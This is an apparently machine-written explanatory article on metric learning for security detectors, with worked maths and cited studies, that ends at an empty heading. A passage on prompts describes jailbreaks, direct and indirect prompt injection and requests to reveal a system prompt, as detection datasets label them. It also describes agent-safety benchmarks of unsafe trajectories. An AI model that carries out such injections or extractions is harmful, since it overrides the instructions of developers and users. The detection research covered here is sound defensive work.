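# Metric learning for separating malicious from benign behaviour

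## What it means to learn a distance between malicious and benign behaviour

Metric learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to measure how far apart two things are. In security, those things are programs, network connections, messages to a chatbot or the actions of an AI agent. Researchers want malicious examples to be close to one another and far from benign ones, so that a detector can compare a new case with known cases and raise an alarm if its nearest neighbours are malicious. Learned detectors often separate malicious from benign cases almost perfectly on familiar data but fail on data from other sources, partly because of how people train them and partly because people use different criteria for calling something malicious.

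### Embeddings and distances

An encoder is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, 32 numbers mark a point in 32-dimensional space, and distance works the same way in both. In *Efficient Malware Analysis Using Metric Embeddings*, Rudd, Krisiloff and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder that reduces 2,381 measurements of a Windows program to 32 numbers.

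Suppose that an encoder with only two output numbers maps an unknown program to u = (3, 4), a known piece of ransomware to r = (6, 8) and a harmless backup tool to b = (4, 3). Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points:

- from u to r: √(3² + 4²) = 5
- from u to b: √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

On this measure the unknown program resembles the backup tool. Cosine similarity ignores how long the vectors are and compares only their directions. It multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

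- for u and r: (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1
- for u and b: (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so u is now at distance 0 from the ransomware and 0.04 from the backup tool. Being closer to the ransomware reverses the earlier verdict on u, even though the encoder has not changed.

Many systems avoid the conflict by rescaling every embedding to length 1. Both u and r then become (0.6, 0.8), and b becomes (0.8, 0.6). The squared Euclidean distance between two rescaled embeddings equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the two measures always rank neighbours in the same order. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues, 2026) rescales embeddings this way. It uses Euclidean distance for training and search because Euclidean distance is a true metric, whereas cosine similarity breaks the triangle inequality, the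 rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

The goal of training fits in one line. Take a reference example (the anchor x), an example with the same label (the positive p) and one with a different label (the negative n). For an encoder f and a distance d, training aims at

d(f(x), f(p)) < d(f(x), f(n))

for every such triple, and penalises the encoder where the inequality fails. An older strategy leaves the measurements as they are and learns only a matrix M in the formula √((u − v)ᵀM(u − v)), which gives some directions more weight than others.

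Security researchers borrowed the idea of learning a distance from other fields. In the early 1990s, researchers built the first Siamese networks to compare handwritten signatures. These networks use two identical encoders with shared weights, one for each item in a pair. Deshagouni and colleagues recount that FaceNet later learned identity-based distances between photographs, so it could match faces absent from its training data. In security, *Task-Aware Meta Learning-based Siamese Neural Network for Classifying Obfuscated Malware* (2021) cites a Siamese malware detector from 2020, and the survey *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025) describes Siamese networks for Android apps and for malware files represented as images.

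### Four kinds of behaviour, and who labels them

Labels for program files come from antivirus products. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file benign if no product detected it on a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and malicious if five or more products without known ties to one another detected it. They discarded everything in between, which keeps the labels reliable but removes the borderline files that an analyst would find hardest to classify.

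A program's run-time behaviour is what it does while running, such as writing files and launching other programs. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) recorded such events in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspect files. The labels again came from antivirus engines, about 55 in this case, and the dataset excluded files detected by at least one engine but fewer than 30 percent of them. The detector therefore learns to use a program's behaviour to predict the verdict of a file scan.

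Analysts also sort malware into families, groups of programs that they regard as variants of one another. Family names differ between antivirus products. *MalDICT* (2023) gives the example of Andromeda, which other products call Androm, Gamarue or Wauchos. In that example, one product also mistakes Andromeda for a different family, Zeus.

For network traffic, the usual unit is the flow, meaning all packets of one connection. *RFC 7011* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), an internet standard, defines a flow more broadly as packets that pass an observation point during a time interval and share certain properties. These are traditionally the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol, together called the "5-tuple". A flow detector typically receives summary statistics, such as the connection's duration and number of packets, but not the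 packets' content.

Experts can label such records one at a time, which is very reliable but very slow, according to the *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020). A faster way is to stage attacks on a test network at known times and label by the timetable. CICIDS2017, a popular collection of more than 2.8 million flows, was labelled this way. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined its raw traffic in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* and found that a flow counted as an attack merely because it ran between an attacker's and a victim's address in the right time window. Many of the supposed web attacks contained no data from the attacker, so they relabelled these flows "Attempted". Zaro (2026) used a later corrected release in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* and counted the attempted flows as benign. The same empty connection could therefore be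 labelled an attack, an attempted attack or benign.

Prompts, the texts that people and programs send to a language model, can be malicious in two ways that are often confused. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's safety training to obtain content that the model learned to refuse. They define prompt injection by how it works, as attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the user's message. In an indirect one, the text is in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. This definition relies on a ranking of authority, in which the developer's instructions stand above the user's and a retrieved document has no authority. Whether a sentence is an attack therefore depends on where it appears and which instructions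 it is meant to override, as well as on its wording.

Dataset builders label prompts by intent or by outcome. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a request to reveal the system prompt is malicious wherever it appears, while a request inside a quoted document to correct a due date is benign. The dataset also includes harmless questions full of attack vocabulary, such as questions about overriding a default setting. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) takes its labels from four existing benchmarks, whose labels do not all describe the same thing. In BeaverTails, for example, each label applies to a question together with its answer, so the same question can be safe in one row and unsafe in another.

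An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file system or a payment service. Its trajectory is the ordered record of its actions and what it observed after each. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 trajectories generated with language models, with the intended outcome of each fixed in advance. An agent that meets a malicious instruction and refuses it counts as safe. Five graduate students audited every trajectory and changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts, though they could see the proposed label as they judged. Agreement on the type of failure was lower. When three annotators independently labelled 50 unsafe trajectories, they matched the benchmark's label for it 67.3 percent of the time.

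For agents, the term shifts from "malicious" to "unsafe". *HINTBench* (2026) covers cases where an agent causes harm even though the user's instructions are benign and nobody attacks the agent. It excludes errors that have no safety consequences. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, bases its failure labels on observable actions and outputs, not on inferred motives. Under its rules, an unauthorised action can count as a failure even if something blocks it.

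### Why a distance and not only a yes or no

An ordinary classifier learns boundaries between the classes in its training data, so when a new malware family appears, somebody has to collect examples and retrain it. With an embedding, an analyst can add a few labelled examples of the new family to a reference gallery and look up the nearest ones without retraining the encoder. Deshagouni and colleagues tested this by training on 453 malware families and then searching among 17 others. For 73.1 percent of the files, the nearest neighbour belonged to the right family, more than twelve times the rate of random guessing. On families used in training, the embedding was only slightly more accurate than a neural classifier, at 94 percent against 91. The gallery still needs correct labels for the new families, and every file in the experiment was malware, so the experiment did not test whether the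 method can separate malware from benign programs.

Search is useful in itself. Rudd and colleagues cite a figure of more than 500,000 new files a day for VirusTotal, and an analyst who finds that an unfamiliar file resembles one a colleague analysed last month can start from the colleague's notes. The same embeddings can also be used for several tasks. Rudd and colleagues trained small models on theirs to detect malware, name its family and tag its attributes, and on several of these tasks they lost little performance despite the compression. Analysts can also group unlabelled files that lie close together and give the whole group a provisional family name.

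Distance can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. A two-class classifier has to label every input benign or malicious. A detector that measures distance can instead pass an input to a person when its embedding lies far from every known example of either class. This works only if the encoder places unfamiliar inputs far from the known ones, which the training inequality doesn't guarantee because it constrains only the training examples.

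### What makes malice hard to place

Labelling behaviour as malicious requires a judgement about intent and permission, unlike face recognition, where two photographs either show the same person or do not. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) defines malware as software that intentionally causes harm, and distinguishes it from "potentially unwanted programs", which may damage privacy or performance without being outright malicious. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) suggests that the two-way split may be too strong, and sketches a ranked scale with a penalty of 0.1 for mistaking a benign program for an unwanted one and 0.9 for mistaking an unwanted one for malware. A distance could naturally express such degrees, but labels with only two values contain no information about them.

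A deeper problem is that whether behaviour is malicious can depend on permission, which the input may not show. *The Company You Keep* (2013) discusses Superuser, an app for taking full control of an Android phone, which is not malicious if the owner installed it on purpose but is dangerous if somebody else did. An encoder gives identical inputs identical embeddings. If it receives only the app's code, the wanted and unwanted copies are at distance zero and training cannot separate them, so the input has to include evidence of permission. The same holds for agents, where *AgentDoG2* counts the use of a normally benign tool as a failure if the target or purpose is not authorised. Zaro handled a version of this problem in network data by deleting, before training, rows of flow statistics that appeared under more than one label, because no detector could be right about them under every label.

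The benign class is also more varied, because it includes everything that hasn't been found to be malicious. Ransomware samples share a purpose, while a spreadsheet, a printer driver and a game share little except that they aren't malicious. An objective that draws all benign examples together treats them as alike. The classes also don't divide neatly by what programs can do. Rudd and colleagues grouped programs by capabilities, such as writing files or sending data over a network, and split every group into a benign and a malicious part because one group could contain both. Qiu and Li keep several prototypes for each class, each a point that represents one cluster of examples, so benign prompts don't have to form a single cluster.

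Finally, attackers change their behaviour in response to the detector. *Detect Professional Malicious User with Metric Learning in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes reviewers who extort online shops. They pair a high star rating with a hostile text, or a low rating with a friendly one, and keep the share of each below the level at which the website reacts. Their ratings alone can look exactly like an ordinary customer's. Malware authors also evade detection. Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first.

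### Error rates and unfamiliar environments

A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign examples it flags as malicious, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious examples it misses. Both depend on the threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alarm, and moving it to lower one rate usually raises the other. Where attacks are rare, even a small FPR can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

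ROC-AUC (also written AUROC) summarises performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random malicious example scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Qiu and Li found that comparing distances to prototypes came within 0.017 ROC-AUC of a trained classifier on all four of their benchmarks, using the same encoder and about a third or less of the labelled examples.

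A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still perform poorly. If half of all attacks score above every benign example, and the other half score above 97 percent of benign examples but below the top 3 percent, the ROC-AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.985. At an FPR of 1 percent, the threshold lies within that top 3 percent, so the detector misses the lower-scoring half of the attacks. For this reason, Zaro fixes the FPR at 1 percent and reports the share of attacks that each detector catches.

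Any such figure is specific to an environment, meaning the setting the data comes from, such as a particular network, time period, dataset, user population or host model. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. Zaro measured one kind of shift with four ordinary classifiers, none of which used metric learning. The classifiers detected between 99.9 and 100 percent of attack flows from families in the training data. Zaro then removed one family at a time from training and tested on the missing one. Average detection fell to 76.2 percent for a random forest and 40.2 percent for XGBoost, both built from decision trees, and to 25.8 and 22.8 percent for two neural networks. These averages give a family with 32 test flows the same weight as one with 5,000, which makes the exact values somewhat uncertain, but the fall is far too large to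 be explained by the weighting.

Time alone had a smaller effect. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earlier flows of each class and tested them on the later ones, the FPR rose from the intended 1 percent to between 1.4 and 1.6 percent. All the flows were recorded over the same five days. In both experiments, the training and test data came from the same network. On another network, a detector has to classify unfamiliar benign traffic as well as unfamiliar attacks.

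## Choosing the training objective

The inequality d(f(x), f(p)) < d(f(x), f(n)) does not specify how much closer the positive should be, or whether a triplet that already satisfies it should keep changing the encoder. The objective, or loss function, determines both. It computes one number from the distances in a batch of training examples, and training changes the encoder to lower that number. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change. An example whose gradient is zero no longer affects the encoder, so objectives differ largely in which examples still have a nonzero gradient late in training.

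### Reweighting the measurements

The oldest approach uses a Mahalanobis distance, √((u − v)ᵀM(u − v)), and learns only the matrix M. In their work on malicious reviewers, Xu and colleagues had no labelled culprits, so they formed a group of users whose ratings and review texts often disagreed. They choose M to minimise the summed distance between members of this group, while keeping the summed distance among users outside it from falling below a constant. M must also never produce a negative squared distance. Without the lower limit, the best M would be zero, which would put all users at the same point. The objective keeps pulling pairs together even when they are already close, so training ends where this pull balances the limit.

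A learned matrix M can change which program is nearest. In the earlier example, plain Euclidean distance put the unknown program u = (3, 4) closer to the backup tool b = (4, 3) than to the ransomware r = (6, 8). If M has 0.64 and 0.36 on its diagonal and −0.48 in the other two places, u is at distance 0 from r and 1.4 from b. But a matrix applies the same stretching and rotation everywhere. If malware forms two clusters with benign programs between them, any matrix that brings the two clusters together also brings the benign programs close to them. A neural encoder can avoid this because it can transform different regions of the space differently, and the remaining objectives are all used to train one.

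### Pairs and triplets with a margin

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun published the pairwise contrastive loss in 2006. For two examples at distance d, with y = 1 if they count as alike and y = 0 if not, it is

L = y·d² + (1 − y)·max(0, m − d)²

The loss pulls a positive pair together with a force that weakens as the two examples get closer and vanishes only at distance zero. It pushes a negative pair apart until the distance between them reaches the margin m, after which the gradient is zero. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining*, object that the loss draws each class towards a single point, although both benign traffic and attacks vary widely.

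The triplet loss constrains only the difference between two distances:

L = max(0, d(x, p) − d(x, n) + m)

Suppose that the positive lies at distance 0.4 from the anchor and the negative at 0.7, and that the margin is 0.5. The order is right, but the gap is 0.3 where the margin requires 0.5, so the loss is 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.2. Any of these movements brings it to zero:

- the positive moves in to 0.2 and the negative stays at 0.7
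- the negative moves out to 0.9 and the positive stays at 0.4
- the positive moves in to 0.3 and the negative out to 0.8

With the same margin, the negative would add nothing to the pairwise loss because it is already more than 0.5 from the anchor, but the loss would keep pulling the positive until it reached the anchor. The triplet loss is zero once the negative is at least 0.5 farther from the anchor than the positive is. A triplet with the positive at 1.0 and the negative at 1.5 therefore also has zero loss, so a varied class can stay spread out.

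The margin's meaning depends on whether the formula uses plain or squared distances. Nandakumar, Schiller and colleagues (2022) use squared distances in *Zero Day Threat Detection Using Metric Learning Autoencoders*. With squared distances, the loss in the example is 0.16 − 0.49 + 0.5 = 0.17, and if only the negative moves, it has to reach a distance of only about 0.81 for the loss to be zero. A margin tuned for one version is therefore wrong for the other. In both versions, a triplet that already satisfies the margin adds nothing to the loss, so the choice of triplets matters a great deal.

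### Temperature in the supervised contrastive loss

The supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon, compares an anchor with the whole batch at once. It comes from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). Let z be an embedding of length 1, P(i) the other examples in the batch with the anchor's label, and A(i) all the other examples in the batch. The loss for anchor i is

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ_{a∈A(i)} exp(zᵢ·z_a/τ) ]

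The product zᵢ·z_p is the cosine similarity, and the fraction is the positive's share of a total summed over every other example. Training raises that share by pulling positives closer and pushing negatives away. The temperature τ controls how strongly the largest similarities dominate the total.

Take a batch of two malicious flows, m₁ = (1, 0) and m₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and two benign ones, b₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and b₂ = (0, 1). Flow m₂ is in a bad place, since its similarity is 0.96 to the benign b₁ and only 0.8 to m₁. At τ = 1, the calculation for two of the anchors runs as follows:

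- For m₁, the positive contributes exp(0.8) = 2.23 and the negatives exp(0.6) = 1.82 and exp(0) = 1. The positive's share is 2.23/5.05 = 0.44, and the loss is −log 0.44 = 0.82.
- For m₂, the positive contributes 2.23 and the negatives exp(0.96) = 2.61 and exp(0.6) = 1.82. The share is 2.23/6.66 = 0.33, and the loss is 1.10.

The batch is symmetrical, so b₂ has the same loss as m₁, and b₁ the same as m₂. At τ = 0.1 every similarity is multiplied by ten before the exponential, which changes the picture:

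| Anchor | Loss at τ = 1 | Loss at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ and b₂ | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| m₂ and b₁ | 1.10 | 1.81 |
| Mean of the batch | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The mean hardly changes, but at the lower temperature almost all of the loss comes from the two flows that lie too close to the other class. The push is also more selective. With m₂ as the anchor, the loss pushes b₁ 1.4 times as hard as b₂ at τ = 1, and 37 times as hard at τ = 0.1.

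The gradient shrinks as the positive's share approaches 1. In this batch, the share can come within a few billionths of 1 at τ = 0.1, but it can't exceed 0.79 at τ = 1 because cosine similarity only ranges from −1 to 1. At τ = 1, the gradient therefore keeps pushing the two classes apart until they lie in opposite directions. When an anchor has several positives, the gradients on them balance once they split the total share equally.

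*Supervised Contrastive Learning* states that its loss is equivalent to a triplet loss with a margin proportional to the temperature τ when there is one positive and one negative. Higher temperatures make training easier, while lower ones focus it on the hardest examples, and the best setting improved performance by nearly 3 percent. *Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports that the gradient from a hard negative shrinks as the batch and the number of positives grow, because the total includes more terms, which limits how far training can focus on hard examples.

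*One Space, Two Views* (2026) applies SupCon to Android malware at τ = 0.05 and shows how much the right objective depends on the task. Its encoder receives two records of each app, one of its code and one of its runtime behaviour. The paper trains two versions of the model that differ only in the weights of the loss terms. The detection version includes SupCon on the labels "benign" and "malware". The other drops SupCon and treats only the two records of the same app as alike, which suits an investigator who wants to match a behaviour log to a file.

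### Ranking pairs

The CoSENT loss, with which Qiu and Li adapted their encoder for prompts, does without anchors. It takes the cosine similarities s_p of all positive pairs in the batch and s_n of all negative pairs, and compares each with each:

L = log(1 + Σ_p Σ_n exp[λ(s_n − s_p)])

Here λ has the same role as 1/τ. The loss pulls a positive pair together if some negative pair is more similar or nearly as similar, even when the two pairs share no examples. It has no target distance, and its gradient is close to zero when every positive pair is much more similar than every negative pair. In the batch of four, both positive pairs have similarity 0.8 and the negative pairs have 0.96, 0.6, 0.6 and 0. At λ = 10 the loss is 2.44, and 95 percent of the double sum comes from m₂ and b₁, the only negative pair more similar than the positive pairs.

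Two harmful prompts may have nothing in common except their label. CoSENT still trains the model to rate them as more similar than any harmful–benign pair, including a dangerous question and a harmless one in nearly the same words. The triplet loss is less strict because it compares distances only from a shared anchor.

### Rare attacks and small batches

Most of these losses need at least two malicious examples in the same batch before they can pull malicious examples together. If 1 percent of flows are attacks and a batch contains 64 random flows, the chance of two or more attacks is only 13 percent. A loss computed on ready-made pairs avoids this problem because each training item already contains two examples. For their triplet network, Wilkie and colleagues draw each flow with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its class, so that batches have equal numbers from every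 class on average.

Another solution removes the need for a second example of the same class. In *Autoencoder-based Deep Metric Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Andresini, Appice and Malerba (2021) train one autoencoder on benign flows and another on attacks. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. For each flow, their detector, RENOIR, uses the reconstruction from the autoencoder for the flow's own class as the positive and the reconstruction from the other autoencoder as the negative. Every flow then has exactly one triplet, however rare its class, but the attack autoencoder still has to learn from the few attacks available.

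Evidence suggests that SupCon handles imbalanced data poorly, although researchers often recommend metric learning for such data. In *A Tale of Two Classes*, Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) trained image encoders on pairs of classes and varied the share of the rarer one. On plant images, a classifier on the SupCon embedding reached 93.7 percent accuracy with equal classes, 56.2 percent when the rarer class made up 5 percent of the training data, and 54.4 percent at 1 percent. The test set was balanced, so guessing would score 50 percent. Cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, reached 81.1, 61.4 and 60.1 percent with extra weight on the rarer class. SupCon fell behind weighted cross-entropy once the rarer class's share dropped to around 20 percent.

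The cause is the number of positives per anchor. Mildenberger and colleagues proved that the upper bound on the gradient in the network's last layer is inversely proportional to that number. In a batch with 990 benign and 10 malicious examples, each benign anchor has 989 positives, so its gradient soon becomes tiny, and the embeddings drift towards a single point. The researchers' first remedy applies SupCon only to the rare class. In the common class, it treats only two altered copies of the same image as positives. This raised accuracy on the plant images to 89.8 percent with a 5 percent minority and 85.4 percent with a 1 percent minority. The second remedy, which did nearly as well, fixes two opposite points, one for each class, and attracts an example to its class's point only while their cosine similarity is below 0.5.

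These results are for images, and the collapse was less consistent on medical data. With 4 percent positive cases, SupCon had a ROC-AUC of 0.619, against 0.724 for cross-entropy, but with 21 percent it had the higher score, 0.848 against 0.798. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) also reports that unequal numbers of positive and negative pairs hurt SupCon's performance, and describes a variant that reweights the negatives by class.

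*Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) derives a related supervised loss from InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that needs no class labels, and finds that this loss beats cross-entropy on skewed data and usually improves further with more negatives. InfoNCE has one positive per anchor, so extra positives cannot weaken its gradient. For security data with few attacks, this favours triplets or single positives in balanced batches over plain SupCon on random batches. Small batches also hurt a triplet loss less, since a triplet needs only three suitable examples.

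### A loss with benign anchors only

Most of the objectives above also gather the known attacks in one region, which gives an unfamiliar attack no reason to land there. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, changed the loss for this reason. "Zero-day" here means an attack class absent from training. Their loss, CLAD, rescales cosine distance to d = (1 − zᵢ·zⱼ)/2, which runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. For each benign anchor i, it adds up

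- the mean of d(zᵢ, z_p)² over the other benign flows p in the batch
- the mean of (1 − d(zᵢ, z_n))² over the malicious flows n in the batch

and averages the result over all benign anchors. Two changes separate it from the pairwise contrastive loss. No malicious flow ever serves as an anchor, so the loss never directly pulls two attacks together. The margin also has its largest possible value, 1, so the push on an attack ends only when it points exactly away from the benign flows. At test time the detector computes the average direction of the benign training flows and raises an alarm for flows that point too far from it.

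The second change partly undoes the first. Once the benign flows form a tight cluster, only one direction is opposite to all of them, and training has to place every known attack there. In the trained embedding, known attacks had an average cosine distance of 1.92 from the benign centre, out of a maximum of 2.

Wilkie and colleagues tested CLAD on Lycos2017, a corrected version of CICIDS2017 with 1.79 million flows. They split each class evenly between training and test, except for two attack classes that appeared only in the test: Heartbleed, which reads a server's memory through a flaw in encryption software, and SQL injection, which inserts database commands through a web form. They tuned each neural model's settings with 200 rounds of random search and averaged the results over 20 training runs. The table gives the ROC-AUC for CLAD and five of the ten models they compared it with. The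 multilayer perceptron is an ordinary neural network trained with cross-entropy, and the last two models were trained only on benign traffic.

| Detector | Known attacks (mean) | Heartbleed | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | 0.9999 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.9996 | 0.072 | 0.996 |
| Siamese network | 0.9991 | 0.692 | 0.997 |
| RENOIR | 0.9998 | 0.781 | 0.992 |
| DUAD | 0.935 | 0.987 | 0.884 |
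| DAE-LR | 0.911 | 0.9998 | 0.778 |

CLAD averaged 0.997 over the two unseen classes, and the next best method, DUAD, averaged 0.936. To catch 95 percent of the unseen attacks, CLAD had to flag 0.5 percent of benign flows, compared with 12 percent for DUAD and 50 percent for the perceptron.

The averages cover only two attack classes, and the advantage over the supervised models comes almost entirely from one of them, Heartbleed, which the perceptron rated as more benign than nearly all benign traffic. All the supervised models detected the other, SQL injection, almost perfectly, perhaps because two other kinds of web attack were in the training data. Judging by the class sizes in Wilkie and colleagues' few-shot paper, the two classes contain only 23 flows together, and that paper excludes them because so few samples would make the evaluation noisy. Repeating the training 20 times measures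 the variation between training runs but does not add attacks to the test. An FPR of 0.5 percent also means roughly 3,500 false alarms in the benign half of the test data.

Another reason for caution is that unseen attacks can lie close to benign traffic in the embedding. Wilkie and colleagues describe unseen attacks as lying at right angles to the benign direction, but in a separate experiment that left out two other attack classes, the unseen attacks had an average cosine distance of 0.043 from the benign centre, or about 17 degrees. Benign flows averaged 0.004, or about 5 degrees. The detector can tell them apart because the benign cluster is so tight, but benign traffic would not have to change much to reach the same region.

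### Learning from ten examples of an attack

The few-shot triplet network is designed for cases where an analyst already has a few examples of each attack. Wilkie and colleagues trained it on 10,000 benign flows and between 10 and 160 flows of each attack class, using every valid triplet in a class-balanced batch. The system classifies a new flow by a majority vote of its nearest neighbours among the stored training flows. The team repeated the whole procedure, including the search for settings, on ten random training subsets.

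On Lycos2017, with one benign and eleven attack classes, the network was compared on macro F1, which combines precision (the share of a detector's positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of cases it finds) and weights all classes equally:

| Attack examples per class | Triplet network | Perceptron with cross-entropy | Nearest neighbours on raw measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.780 | 0.762 | 0.758 |
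| 40 | 0.835 | 0.789 | 0.822 |
| 160 | 0.845 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

With 10 examples, the triplet network flagged 0.15 percent of benign flows, compared with 1.3 percent for the perceptron, but its recall was lower (0.76 against 0.85). On CICIDS2017, which has fewer classes and measurements, nearest neighbours on the raw measurements beat the triplet network with 10 or 20 examples per attack, and the two were almost equal with more examples. Training an encoder therefore helped little where the raw distances already worked.

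Results also varied considerably. When the network only had to separate malicious from benign flows on CICIDS2017, its F1 fell from 0.956 with 20 examples to 0.861 with 40, then rose to 0.961 with 80. More data should not lower F1 that much, so differences of one or two points between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

The two designs by Wilkie and colleagues need different decision rules. For CLAD, distance to the benign centre gave a ROC-AUC above 0.999 in validation, while distance to the nearest neighbour gave 0.645. For the triplet network, a vote among neighbours worked best of the rules tested. CLAD gives benign traffic one centre, whereas a triplet loss lets a class occupy several regions, so the distance to its centre means little. When Wilkie and colleagues gave both CLAD and the ordinary pairwise loss a nearest-neighbour classifier, average recall was similar, at 0.888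 and 0.877. CLAD mainly added an embedding in which distance to one central point is informative.

### Do these losses beat cross-entropy?

For a predicted probability q that an example is malicious, and a label y of 1 or 0, cross-entropy is

L = −[y·log q + (1 − y)·log(1 − q)]

The gradient of binary cross-entropy with respect to the network's raw score is q − y, where q is the predicted probability and y is the label. It shrinks toward zero as the prediction becomes confident and correct. The loss is computed on each example separately, so it needs neither pairs nor triplets. The layer before the output still provides an embedding, but the loss doesn't set distances between examples of the same class.

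Doubts about the gains claimed for new metric losses go back to image recognition. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) examined four years of papers that often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. They found that researchers had tested new losses with different network architectures, embedding sizes and optimisers from those used for the old ones, and had tuned their models on the test data. Under equal conditions, recent losses were only slightly better than the classic ones, and sometimes no better. *Understanding what works and why in Deep Metric Learning*, a report on Weights & Biases, describes a similar plateau when losses are trained under equal conditions.

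The few-shot results on network traffic have the same kind of problem, because the triplet network and the perceptron differ in more than their loss. Both trained on class-balanced batches, in which attacks are far more common than in reality. The triplet network then classified each flow by a vote among stored flows that were mostly benign, which restored the true proportions and kept false alarms rare. The perceptron's output had no such correction. In a separate test on CICIDS2017 with 10 examples per attack, Wilkie and colleagues kept the triplet embedding but balanced the stored flows, and the false positive rate rose from 0.025 percent to 27 percent. With a linear classifier on the same embedding, it was 19 percent. Much of the triplet network's advantage in false alarms therefore comes from the decision rule, and a perceptron with a higher alarm threshold might recover part of it.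 The perceptron's CICIDS2017 scores don't help settle this, because they are identical to four decimal places at all five training sizes, which looks like an error.

Nandakumar and colleagues kept more of the system constant. They trained an autoencoder to recognise unseen attack types, either with its reconstruction loss alone or with a triplet loss added, leaving out each of nine attack types in turn. Adding the triplet loss raised average recall from 0.65 to 0.71 and precision from 0.82 to 0.85, while average ROC-AUC stayed at 0.91. For ransomware, recall rose from 0.48 to 0.56, but ROC-AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.87. The triplet loss thus helped at the chosen threshold without improving the overall ranking. The comparison did not include cross-entropy.

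The work on prompts also does not show whether a metric-learning loss works better than cross-entropy. Fine-tuning with CoSENT raised the accuracy of Qiu and Li's prototype detector by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points over the same encoder before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with cross-entropy on the same labels might have raised it as much. Their trained classifier also used the CoSENT embedding, so comparing it with the prototypes tests the decision rule, not the loss.

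A fair test on security data would train the same encoder with each loss, use the same batches and decision rule, and leave out many attack families in turn. None of these studies did all of that. Meanwhile, developers can combine the losses. *CITADEL* (2025), a malware detector for data that changes over time, trains on the sum of a classification loss, a weighted SupCon term and a third term computed on unlabelled files.

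## Deciding which examples count as alike

Every loss in the previous section starts from examples already sorted as alike or different. This sorting determines what the distance measures, and the loss affects how well the encoder learns it. If the training pairs treat all ransomware as alike, a better loss will pull the ransomware families together more efficiently instead of separating them.

Mocko and Chudá (2026), in *Self-Supervised Representations for Binary Program Clustering*, varied the pairs but kept the training methods the same. They used methods that learn from positive pairs alone, with measurements of Windows files from two public collections, EMBER and Bodmas. In some runs, they paired files with the same family label, counting all benign files as one family. In others, they paired a file with an altered copy in which values from other files replaced about 30 percent of the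 measurements. They then clustered the embeddings and computed the clusters' homogeneity, which is 100 percent if every cluster contains a single label and 0 if a file's cluster gives no information about its label.

| Method and pairs | Bodmas, malicious or benign | Bodmas, family | EMBER, malicious or benign | EMBER, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, same label | 99.4 | 84.9 | 91.4 | 75.9 |
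| BYOL, altered copy | 73.1 | 71.7 | 52.9 | 66.2 |
| SimSiam, same label | 98.5 | 80.9 | 90.4 | 76.5 |
| SimSiam, altered copy | 77.8 | 75.3 | 56.4 | 68.9 |
| Barlow Twins, same label | 77.4 | 68.4 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| VICReg, same label | 38.9 | 28.9 | 42.5 | 47.6 |

BYOL and SimSiam, which share a loss function, scored 21 to 38 points lower on the malicious-or-benign label and 6 to 13 points lower on families when trained on altered copies instead of same-label pairs. The loss also matters, since Barlow Twins and VICReg did much worse than BYOL and SimSiam with same-label pairs, and VICReg's results varied widely from run to run.

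The gap between the two kinds of pairs is probably smaller on new files, because Mocko and Chudá computed homogeneity on the training files, whose labels the same-label runs had already used. On EMBER, a method that uses no labels and alters each file only with values from its 100 nearest neighbours reached a family homogeneity of 77.5 percent, slightly above the best result with same-label pairs. Its homogeneity on the malicious-or-benign label was only 71.8 percent.

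### Two kinds of ransomware and a backup tool

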